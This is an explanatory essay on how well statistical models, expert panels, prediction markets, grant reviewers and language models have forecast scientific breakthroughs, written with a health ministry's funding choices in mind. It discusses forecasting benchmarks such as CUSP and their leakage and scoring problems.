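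The forecasts met the standard in six of nine broad fields. In computing, 5 per cent of communities with at least 20 papers in 2014 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 43 per cent of those the model flagged. Eight of its top ten computing forecasts were right, including the internet of things. It did less well in infectious disease, the health ministry's subject. There, 21 of 971 communities grew exceptionally, and the model flagged 29, including nine of those 21.

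These figures are slightly too high. Klavans and colleagues chose the weights for the four signs using the outcomes of forecasts for 2013 and 2014, including some of the forecasts they then reported as successes. A forecaster in 2014 would not have known those outcomes. The weights were broadly similar when the team used other years, so this probably made little difference.

A bigger concern for a funder is that the model mostly detects momentum. All ten of the top computing forecasts were for communities already at their peak share in 2014. After physicists found a practical way to make graphene in 2004, researchers moved in from nearby subjects such as carbon nanotubes, and a model like this could have detected that movement. But nobody could have predicted the method from the growth of those communities before 2004.

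### Early signs of prizewinning topics

*Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that a topic would lead to a breakthrough of the kind that wins a Nobel Prize or similar award, because a topic can grow quickly without producing anything important. Kris Willis, a former NIH official who worked on the study, describes the method in *Making Our Own Luck*. The team sorted about 18 million papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, into roughly 50,000 topics and chose 21 famous breakthroughs. They then rebuilt the map of topics for each year, using only papers that had appeared by then, to see what the 21 breakthroughs had looked like before they became famous.

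The best sign of a coming breakthrough was a high percentage of new papers in a topic, according to *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026), a summary by a researcher outside the team. Highly influential papers were another sign, and topics that led to breakthroughs had also merged with other topics more often. Willis reports that the full pattern appeared an average of five years before the breakthrough. The model flagged only four or five topics a year, few enough for a funder to examine each one.

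When the team tested the model on the years 1994 to 1997, it flagged 18 topics. Willis counts 17 that led to breakthroughs, including the directed evolution of enzymes, which won a Nobel Prize in 2018. The exception was a group of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew after researchers linked it to heart problems. Townson counts two topics without a major award. The second is probably the development of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV, which Willis calls an under-recognised breakthrough. Either count is impressive, but the sample is small. If we treat the 18 topics as a random sample, even 17 successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 73 per cent. We also need to know how many prizewinning topics the model missed, and Willis says only that it may not catch them all.

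How early these warnings came is also debatable. Leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, is one of Willis's main examples. Jeffrey Friedman's team identified the gene in 1994, three papers showed in 1995 that it produced a hormone controlling body weight, and the model's signal appeared in the data for 1996. That was 14 years before Friedman and Douglas Coleman won a Lasker Award in 2010, but a funder with the model would have learned that leptin was important only after the central discovery. The sequencing of the human genome was also counted as a success, although the US government had started paying for it in 1990.

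NIH's *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs* describes an algorithm that scans more than 35 million publications for topics likely to produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years. One of its examples is drugs for HER2-low breast cancer, where the flagged papers already included evidence that a drug helped patients live longer. Such a prediction could still help the ministry speed up a treatment.

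Willis proposes an experiment to test whether money makes the topics the model flagged more productive, which no study of past papers can show. Funders would take all the topics flagged between 2018 and 2023, probably about 30, and choose half at random for generous support, at a cost of perhaps $300 million a year. They would compare the two halves after five and ten years. The topics should date from before the announcement, because researchers might start to write papers that trigger the signal if they knew it brought money.

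Approved drugs are closer to what a health ministry wants than prizes are. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (2026) used publications and citations to find topics that would later yield drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The model identified 80 per cent of the target drugs in advance, and 65 per cent at least eight years before approval. The vast majority of these identifications came before phase 2 trials, which are usually the first real test of whether a drug works. Like the search for prizewinners, the model works only on topics that scientists are already writing about.

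### Links between concepts

Maillart and colleagues tried to look earlier, at links between concepts that might come before a breakthrough. Shared neighbours, meaning concepts linked to both members of a pair, were among the most useful signs that the two would appear together. Each shared neighbour adds 1/ln(*n*) to the pair's score, where *n* is the number of concepts it is linked to. A specialised neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43, and a general one with 1,000 links adds 0.14. Two concepts that often appear with the same rare technique are therefore better candidates for a link than two that appear with "algorithm".

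For forecasts five years ahead, though, the most useful fact was whether the two concepts were already linked. Some of the model's high accuracy must therefore come from predicting that existing links will last. The team trained and tested the model within one area at a time, such as quantum computing or neural implants, so a user has to choose an area before the model can suggest anything.

Models that rely on lists of concepts miss those too new to be listed. In MacIntyre's Stone Age example, no such list would have included the wheel. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which used only concepts that occurred at least nine times, warns that this approach favours established topics and may miss promising emerging ones. Shi and Evans's keywords have a similar weakness, since curators add new ones as research on a subject builds up.

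### Which questions the forecasts answer

| Forecast | Occurrence | Timing | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Evans | Whether topics will be combined, mainly in ordinary research | Next year | Partly, as a set of topics | No |
| FUSE | Whether a topic or term will become prominent | Two to five years | No | No |
| Klavans and colleagues | Whether a community will grow fast | Three years | No | No |
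| Davis and colleagues | Whether a topic will produce a breakthrough | Up to twelve years | No | Only once the topic is active |
| Maillart and colleagues | Whether two concepts will be linked | One to five years | Partly, as a pair of concepts | No, the user chooses the area |

The mergers that Davis and colleagues detected come closest to showing where a result will come from, because they show which topics are coming together. Their map places two papers close together if later papers often cite both (co-citation). Before 1998, plant and worm researchers had each come across RNA interference but did not cite each other, so a search for merging topics would probably have found little to connect them.

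## The record of human forecasters

Statistical models can rank only topics that researchers have already written about, so funders who want to look further ahead usually ask experts. One well-known wrong forecast by an expert dates from 11 September 1933. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good grounds for saying so, based on an experiment in his Cambridge laboratory. Physicists there had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced.

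Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. Soon afterwards he thought of a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and the reaction would keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. He tried several wrong ones and had almost given up by December 1938. That month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, a sign that the atoms had split. The first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

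Rutherford was wrong about whether the breakthrough would happen, while Szilard was right about that and about most of the route to it. Either man would have advised a funder to support nuclear physicists, but chemists made the decisive observation.

One mistake is weak evidence of how well experts forecast, because people remember it for being a mistake. Someone who wanted to praise experts could instead cite Rutherford's 1920 prediction of the neutron, which his colleague James Chadwick found 12 years later. Science News has collected examples of both successes and failures. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves about two decades before anyone detected them, and Francis Crick worked out roughly how cells make proteins from genes soon after the discovery of the double helix. But nearly everyone expected the expansion of the universe to be slowing down until astronomers found in 1998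 that it was speeding up.

These scientists deserve credit for their successes because they committed to their predictions in advance. Several had a theory or pattern that implied something was missing, as physicists did with the Higgs boson. But a good pattern can still mislead. Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to describe three unknown elements that chemists found within 15 years, and later predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen that do not exist. Whole sets of forecasts are a better guide to forecasters' accuracy than famous successes or failures.

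### Thirteen inventions in 1937

In 1937 a US government committee tried to identify the inventions that were about to change American life. William Ogburn, co-author of the 1922 list of multiple discoveries, directed the work. The committee's report, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The report singled out thirteen inventions: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, fax, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb and land steeply, and crops grown in trays without soil.

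The committee gave no probabilities and set no rule for scoring the list. If success means wide use by 1965, at least seven of the thirteen inventions succeeded: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, cellulose fibres, synthetic rubber and television. Fax did not come into wide use until the 1980s, and petrol from coal never became important in the United States.

All thirteen inventions already existed in some form, so the committee was forecasting which of them would spread. It missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers. Missing antibiotics may be excusable because medicine was largely outside its scope, but Fleming's paper on penicillin was already eight years old. The committee also arranged its chapters by industry, such as farming, transport and power, so a reader could learn where people would use new inventions but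 not which science would produce the next one.

### Questionnaires in rounds

Asking a committee has the drawback that confident or senior members can sway the rest. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, tried to avoid this with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately. They worked with RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force. For scientific breakthroughs, they proceeded as follows:

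1. They asked a panel to list breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which produced 49 items.
2. They asked each member for the probability that each item would happen in various periods, and worked out the year by which that person gave it a 50 per cent chance.
3. They showed the panel the range of answers and asked members with unusual opinions for their reasons.
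4. They passed these reasons on and asked again, then reported the middle answer (the median) for 31 items.

There were six panels on different subjects. About 150 people received invitations and 82 replied, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

The breakthroughs panel expected general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 and controlled fusion power between 1983 and 2000. Neither happened. The panel gave the latest dates to its wilder ideas, such as controlling gravity and communicating by telepathy.

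Members' forecasts tended to converge from round to round, but this is weak evidence that they were becoming more accurate. Their median date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item between rounds and thought the new wording might explain some of the change.

In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), Helmer reported Robert Ament's check of earlier Delphi forecasts. Experts had given some events a 60 per cent chance of happening by the time of the check, and about 60 per cent of those events had happened. This is good calibration, but Ament published the check in 1970, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2000.

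Gordon and Helmer did not ask which field a breakthrough would come from, though the wording of an item sometimes implied an answer. One item was the control of hereditary defects "through molecular engineering", and gene therapy did come from molecular biology. But the panel never considered whether another field might have achieved the same result. Gordon and Helmer warned that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, and could only narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present.

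### Japan's surveys

The Japanese government has run Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, each looking about 30 years ahead, and has since checked the results. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how expert panels assessed the first five surveys, which contained 4,320 topics. The panels judged each topic fully realised, partly realised or not realised. They did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to determine.

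About 70 per cent of the topics had been at least partly realised. The figure depends heavily on the word "partly", as we can see from the results about 20 years after each survey, which the Institute for Future Engineering in Tokyo gives in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011):

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
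| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If we weight each survey by its number of topics, 71 per cent of topics were at least partly realised after 20 years, but only about 18 per cent were fully realised. The assessors were sometimes generous with partial credit. By the end of 2009 they had given partial credit to a topic about explaining the basis of human emotion in the brain and another about bringing the earth's heat budget into balance.

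The later surveys were harder, so the falling share of fully realised topics doesn't necessarily mean that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. Topics that the experts expected to be realised soon fell from 24 per cent of the first survey to less than 2 per cent of the fifth. Some topics were also not due yet after 20 years. In a newer check of 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, the Institute for Future Engineering (2023) again found about 70 per cent at least partly realised.

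Medicine did fairly well when partial successes counted, but the experts kept pushing back the dates for some of its most wanted results. In 1977 they expected a way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In 1987 they expected it by 2002 or 2005, depending on whether the question appeared under life science or medicine, and in the ninth survey they expected a drug by 2023. They also expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. Other results came sooner than they expected. The 1992 survey had 46 life science topics that they expected after 2010, and the assessors judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In the sixth survey, just before scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the experts forecast the cloning of livestock from body cells for 2015. Yokoo points out that a median answer hides the minority who may have foreseen a breakthrough.

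The surveys also show that experts can forecast a need correctly without identifying the technology that will meet it. The assessors said that about 30 per cent of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys were unrealised because another technology had appeared. For example, the experts had expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to connect nearly every country by 2004. People did get worldwide digital connections, but mostly through other technologies. A government that had funded only ISDN research would have paid for the wrong technology, despite a fairly good forecast of what people would want.

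### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds score the list. They scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

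About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The best-rated included satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, while two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation. The judges differed a lot in how many forecasts they accepted, especially where the wording was vague, as in "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, also scored the list and got a similar result, with 49 clear successes and about 25 near misses.

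Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list, so the 45 per cent that came true is a very poor result. If they gave each item a 92 per cent chance, their Brier score would be about 0.47, compared with 0.25 for giving every item a 50 per cent chance. Muehlhauser considers a kinder reading, that they agreed only that each innovation had a good chance, but finds it less plausible. They also gave odds for 25 "less likely" innovations that implied chances of up to 83 per cent, so they must have been more confident than that about the main 100.

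Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, according to the innovation each one predicted, and found that about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener did not forecast which fields the decisive ideas would come from. Satellite television, for instance, is a communications technology, but it also needed rockets and solar cells.

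Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions in the study had come true or were on the way to doing so. Forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and their expertise in the subject of the prediction was unrelated to it. If that still holds, microbiologists may be no better than other scientists at telling the ministry what microbiology will achieve.

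### Why computing was easier

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which people could already see in 1967. Two years earlier, Gordon Moore had pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. A cautious forecaster in 1967 who assumed doubling only every two years would have predicted about 90,000 times as many components per chip by 2000, and doubling every three years would still have given about a 2,000-fold increase. Either way, computers would become cheap enough for almost any business, so the forecast would have been right even if the estimated trend was far off, whereas nobody had a comparable trend for human hibernation.

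Schnaars and Carvalho (2004) provide some support for this in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*. They found that experts' failures to foresee how computers would change people's lives all came before 1950, when there was little trend yet to extrapolate.

But we can't tell from Albright's scores alone whether the trends were responsible. Only one of the nine fields stood out, and it differed from the others in several ways. Businesses were already using computers in 1967, so it was easier to forecast that many more would use them than to forecast something new. A broad forecast about computers, which people can use for almost anything, may also be more likely to come true than one about a particular medical treatment. Fye (2013) likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from the data.

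Forecasters who rely on trends can also read too much into them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases many of his forecasts on exponential trends in computing. Dan Luu scored his forecasts and found only 7 per cent accurate, while Kurzweil has claimed 78 per cent, according to Hines. The two figures may cover different forecasts, but a gap this large suggests that the scoring standards were also very different.

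A steady trend is most useful to the ministry for forecasting whether and when a result will arrive. If the cost of reading DNA falls steadily, the ministry can plan for the year when every hospital can afford to identify bacteria by their DNA. It can't use the trend to predict whether the next cheaper method will come from chemists or electrical engineers.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

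In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser examined how far his employer, a large American grantmaker, could trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that he had learned little of value from past forecasts, and vague wording was one of the main reasons. He cites several RAND forecasts from 1964, including one that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 and another that a central store of information would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The second forecast could describe the early internet or be decades too soon, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

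Some old forecasts are precise enough to score. One from 1972 was that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000, and the true figure was about 370. But such forecasts are mostly about things people already measure. Breakthroughs are much harder to forecast precisely, because the forecaster has to describe something nobody has made yet.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and few studies compared the forecasts with those of a simple method. If 70 per cent of the forecasts came true, we can't tell whether the forecasters were skilful or had chosen easy questions. In Japan's case, the organisers could have asked ordinary graduates the same questions in 1971 and compared the results. Muehlhauser adds that many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers. The best-designed studies he knew of, by the psychologist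 Philip Tetlock, avoided most of these problems. But they dealt largely with politics and economics, and few of their ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the main results in 2005.

### SciCast

SciCast was a later attempt to collect forecasts that people could score. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) called it the largest prediction market for science and technology. IARPA, which also ran FUSE, funded it. Participants saw the crowd's current probability for an event and could raise or lower it.

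Markets of this kind usually use a logarithmic rule to reward people. Suppose the market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and you raise it to 60. You gain ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 points, if the event happens, and lose ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 points, if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 60 per cent expects to gain about 0.02 points from this move, and would expect less from moving the probability to any other figure. People therefore have a reason to state what they believe, and few of the older forecasters had such a reason.

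SciCast was also "combinatorial" (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, *SciCast*), meaning participants could make one forecast depend on another. A health ministry could use such a market to estimate how likely a new antibiotic is if a certain method of growing soil bacteria works, and how likely it is if the method fails. A large difference would be a reason to fund the method.

In *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events*, IARPA reported that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took part in forecasting more than 700 questions, and that the forecasts beat its accuracy benchmarks by up to 40 per cent. An improvement of that size would lower a Brier score of 0.25 to 0.15. The 40 per cent figure is the best result, and the average improvement may have been much smaller.

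Even SciCast's questions could be hard to settle. When it launched, its forecasters gave slightly more than a 50 per cent chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017. Amazon first delivered a parcel to a customer by drone in December 2016, but in a small private trial, so the answer depends on what counts as commercial. That question covered only whether and when something would happen. To forecast which field a result will come from, a market's organisers would have to write questions about the field and set rules in advance for deciding which discipline produced the result.

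### Grant reviewers as forecasters

Scientists who review grant applications also make forecasts. A reviewer who gives an application a good score is predicting that it will lead to good research, and we can compare the score with the results. Leila Agha and Danielle Li, one of the economists who traced patents back to NIH grants, made this comparison in *Big names or big ideas* (2015) for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008.

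Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants, career stage and institution, in case the reviewers were merely rewarding famous people. A grant with a score one standard deviation worse (about ten places out of 100) still led on average to 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers and 14 per cent fewer patents.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 per cent, because the NIH now rejects most applications and the hard choices are between good applications. Within this group, the scores identified the most productive grants only slightly better than random guessing.

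Both findings can be true, because a difference in averages may be small compared with the differences between individual grants. Suppose that citations per grant follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of grants getting between 0.3 and 3.3 times the typical number. If one grant's score is one standard deviation worse than another's, and it is therefore expected to get 15 per cent fewer citations, the better-scored grant will get more citations only about 54 per cent of the time. If the scores differ by half as much, the figure falls to about 52 per cent.

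An agency that awards thousands of grants would still gain from following the scores, since a small advantage adds up over many choices. The health ministry can fund only ten groups, so it would gain much less. It could use reviewers to remove weak applications, but small differences in score among the good ones would hardly help it choose. Even the evidence for removing weak applications is incomplete, because both teams studied only grants that the NIH had funded and could not see what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money.

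NIH scores were not meant to compare fields, since each committee ranks applications mostly within its own topic. A microbiologist and a physicist might both score well in different committees with applications for work on resistant infections, but neither committee has to judge which discipline is more likely to produce a treatment.

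## Language models as forecasters of research

Grant reviewers usually know one field well. A large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, has learned from papers in nearly every field. In principle, the health ministry could ask one model to compare microbiology with chemistry and physics, a comparison no NIH committee has to make. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well these models forecast research.

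### Testing a model on science it has not seen

Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. To test how well a model forecasts research, researchers choose a result that appeared after the cutoff and ask the model about it as though it were still in the future. They can score thousands of forecasts this way without the 20-year wait that the organisers of Japan's surveys faced.

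The main danger is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. For example, a journal article from March may have been online as a preprint the summer before, when the model was still in training. A question may contain a name that researchers coined for the discovery. A model that can search the web may find the paper.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) took precautions against each of these when they built CUSP, a large test described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They dated each result by its earliest appearance in any of several databases and removed newly coined names from the questions. When models wrote their own proposals, another model checked the proposals for names coined after the cutoff.

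Hindsight can still leak in through the choice of question. Whoever writes the question knows what scientists found, so the question itself gives the model a hint, which a funder doesn't get, that a certain combination of ideas is worth asking about.

### What CUSP found

CUSP covers 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, including biology, medicine, physics and artificial intelligence. Most come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest from popular AI papers and public rankings of AI systems. Wu and colleagues turned the results into 17,429 questions of four kinds: whether a result would appear by a given date, which of four methods would produce it, how the model would solve the problem, and when the result would appear. They tested six models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025.

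| Task | Range across the six models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method from four options | 43% to 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Saying whether the result would come | 45% to 53% correct | 50% by guessing, 57% by always saying no |
| Proposing a method | 2.1 to 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real one | |
| Dating the result | Typically 4 to 26 months too late | |

GPT-5.4 was best at both choosing and proposing a method. Always answering "no" would have predicted whether a result would come better than any model did. The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.4 reported an average confidence of 70 per cent in its yes-or-no answers, but only about half of those answers were right.

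Always answering no scores 57 per cent because no is the correct answer to 3,656 of the 6,411 yes-or-no questions. If the questions whose correct answer is yes count as much in total as those whose correct answer is no, always answering no scores 50 per cent and the models score between 48 and 52 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

### The opioid question

How we interpret these scores depends on where CUSP's false cases come from. Wu and colleagues made them by having a language model alter real findings so that they were no longer true, rather than by collecting projects that failed.

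One real finding, from December 2025, concerns the receptor in nerve cells that morphine acts on. Researchers found compounds that make the receptor favour releasing a molecule called GTP over binding it. In mice, such a compound strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. When asked whether anyone would show this by December 2025, GPT-5.4 answered no, citing the low base rate of such specific findings. The altered question was whether anyone would show this preference for releasing GTP *without* stronger or longer pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered yes, so it got both questions wrong.

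The first answer was reasonable. A claim this narrow, invented in advance, will nearly always turn out false, so a good forecaster will nearly always answer no. In CUSP, however, 43 per cent of such claims are true because they come from published papers.

The second answer may not be wrong. "No" counts as the correct answer to an altered question because the original paper does not support the altered result. The model that checked these questions was told to use only that paper's text, so nobody established whether another laboratory had reported the altered result.

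Many alterations just raise a number. One real finding was a film one micrometre thick that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and the altered version raises this to 75. A forecaster might reasonably give the real claim an 8 per cent chance and the altered one 5 per cent, which ranks them correctly. But the forecaster has to answer yes or no, so it answers no to both and scores 50 per cent. It also looks badly overconfident, because it was more than 90 per cent sure of each answer and only half were right.

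Any model that gives the same answer to both versions scores 50 per cent, however much it knows about the subject. The six models came close to doing that:

| Model | Said yes to true claims | Said yes to altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 22% |

CUSP shows that these models cannot tell a real finding from a close variant of it. That is weak evidence about whether they can tell a likely advance from an unlikely one, which is what the ministry would ask.

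Two other results suggest that the wording of the questions matters a lot. GPT-5.4 also scored near 50 per cent on findings from before its cutoff, many of which it had probably read about. When Wu and colleagues let it search the web freely, where the answers were available, it still scored only 60 per cent. In one case it found the right paper and answered yes, but missed that the altered question added a condition about particles smaller than two nanometres.

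Other evidence suggests that the models have a real weakness. With free use of the web, another model got 78 per cent, so a careful reader can find the answers to most of the questions. Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same background material for 100 results in AI. The people got 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5 per cent. However, many of the results were already out when the people took part, so some may have half-remembered the answers, even though they were asked to skip any results they recognised. GPT-4o also has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

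### Recognising a method and naming one

GPT-5.4's 79 per cent depends on someone having already put the right method on a list of four, which makes it less useful to a funder than it looks. A model can find the right method by ruling out the other three. The wording may also help, since the right option describes what scientists did and a language model made up the others. One could check this by showing models only the options and seeing whether they still beat 25 per cent.

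When the models had to suggest a method themselves, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real one. A score of 3 or 4 means the proposal was in roughly the right area but lacked the key specifics. Its proposals scored higher for feasibility, so many were plausible plans that differed from what the scientists did. Newer models improved mostly in specificity, which rose from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4, while the score for matching the real method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A language model gave all these scores, which correlated only weakly (0.34) with human experts' scores on a sample of 60.

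A proposal with a low match may still be good, since a problem can have several solutions and scientists may have published only one so far. But a ministry that funded only the laboratory equipped for GPT-5.4's method would usually have missed the method that worked.

Neither task requires a model to forecast which field a result will come from. The four options in the opioid question are all ways of designing a drug for the same receptor. In another question, about predicting how proteins bind to other molecules, all four options are types of machine learning. A model could get every such question right without choosing between pharmacology and computer science.

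### Why the dates come out late

GPT-5.4 predicted the opioid finding for November 2029, almost four years too late. All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, and Wu and colleagues warn that this could delay investment in fast-moving fields.

Some of this lateness would appear even if the models were perfectly calibrated, because forecasts can be checked only against results that have already arrived. Suppose that 100 results are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a forecaster predicts the average, five years, for each. After two years, about 20 will have arrived, after one year on average. The forecasts for those 20 would look four years too late on average, although nothing was wrong with them. To measure the real bias, researchers would have to include the results that have not yet arrived.

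The models' ranking on dates is not very informative either. LLaMA 3.3 did best, but many of its guesses clustered around the middle of 2025, fairly close to the average true date of February 2025. Wu and colleagues point out that always guessing the average date would have beaten every model. No forecaster could have known that average in advance.

They have also begun to collect questions about future events, which avoids leakage altogether. One question was when an AI system would score 83 per cent on a test of using a computer. The record in April 2026 was 79.6 per cent, and a system reached 83 per cent in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is a fairer test, but the first questions to be settled are bound to be those about events that happened quickly.

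### Forecasts of AI papers

Several other studies in 2026 tested forecasts of AI research, a field where most papers appear online immediately, with a date. The studies differ mainly in how much of the answer they give the model.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models only a topic and its recent papers and asked for five research ideas. They repeated this for 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly dates, for a total of 624 cases. A case counted as a hit if at least one idea matched a paper from roughly the next three to four months. GPT-4.1 had a hit in 49 per cent of cases when given up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 76 per cent when given a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 papers.

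Hits were easy to get because an idea had, on average, 313 new papers it could match. Vague ideas also did better, as vague forecasts did in the RAND studies of the 1960s. A small model, Qwen2.5-14B, had hits in 95 per cent of cases using summaries, but its ideas were much broader than GPT-4.1's. Across the models in this part of the study, the broadest ideas matched a paper 41 per cent of the time and the most specific ones 21 per cent. The study also does not rule out that some models had seen the later papers in training.

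*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on papers from 2024 and tested it on 819 from 2025. The model is given a research question from a later paper and up to five earlier papers cited there, and it writes a proposal. Training raised its score for matching later work from 63.0 to 69.7. Experts compared 60 of its proposals with ones based on published papers and preferred each kind 25 times, with ten ties.

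The untrained model's scores are the most interesting for a funder. It scored 62.6 with the question alone, almost as much as with the question and the papers, but only 51.3 with the papers alone. The question someone was going to ask was therefore more useful to the model than the papers they had read.

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 98,000 AI papers. A model receives the few earlier papers that a new paper relied on most and must write the new paper's title and abstract. Another model then scores the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real ones. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, while submitting one of the earlier papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31. Letting GPT-5 also search the older literature raised its score only to 5.86.

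One of GPT-5's best attempts, which scored 9, shows how much the earlier papers can reveal about the result. The real paper found a pattern inside language models that indicates whether a question can be answered from the text provided. The earlier papers included one on similar patterns for true and false statements and several on unanswerable questions, and GPT-5 combined the two ideas. Picking out those papers would already be much of the work of predicting the result.

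Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models the most help, showing them a research goal and two methods and asking which method scored better on a benchmark. A small model they trained on such pairs was right 77.1 per cent of the time, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. They left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which made the task easier. They also did not split the main test by date, so the small model may have learned from papers published after the ones it was judging. Both methods in each pair had already worked well enough for someone to report a score.

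| Test | What the model is given | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Tang and colleagues | A topic and its recent papers | Five ideas |
| Wang and colleagues | A question and earlier papers | A research plan |
| Ajith and colleagues | The main papers the new one builds on | Its title and abstract |
| Mule and colleagues | A goal and two methods | The better method |

None of these tasks involves predicting which field a result will come from. Another of PreScience's seven tasks comes closer. The model gets the names of a team's members and ranks earlier papers by how likely the team's next paper is to build on them. A physics paper near the top of the list would be a forecast that the team will draw on physics. But the ministry couldn't supply those names, because it is still trying to choose the team.

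### Newer models

Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) tested five of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. To limit leakage, they dropped any paper that at least one of the models could recall from its title.

Their method resembles the game of twenty questions. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the unknown paper and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the right answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability *p*, the answer adds −log₂ *p* bits to the total. A probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 adds 3. The game ends when the first model correctly describes the paper's central idea, and the total measures how much help it needed.

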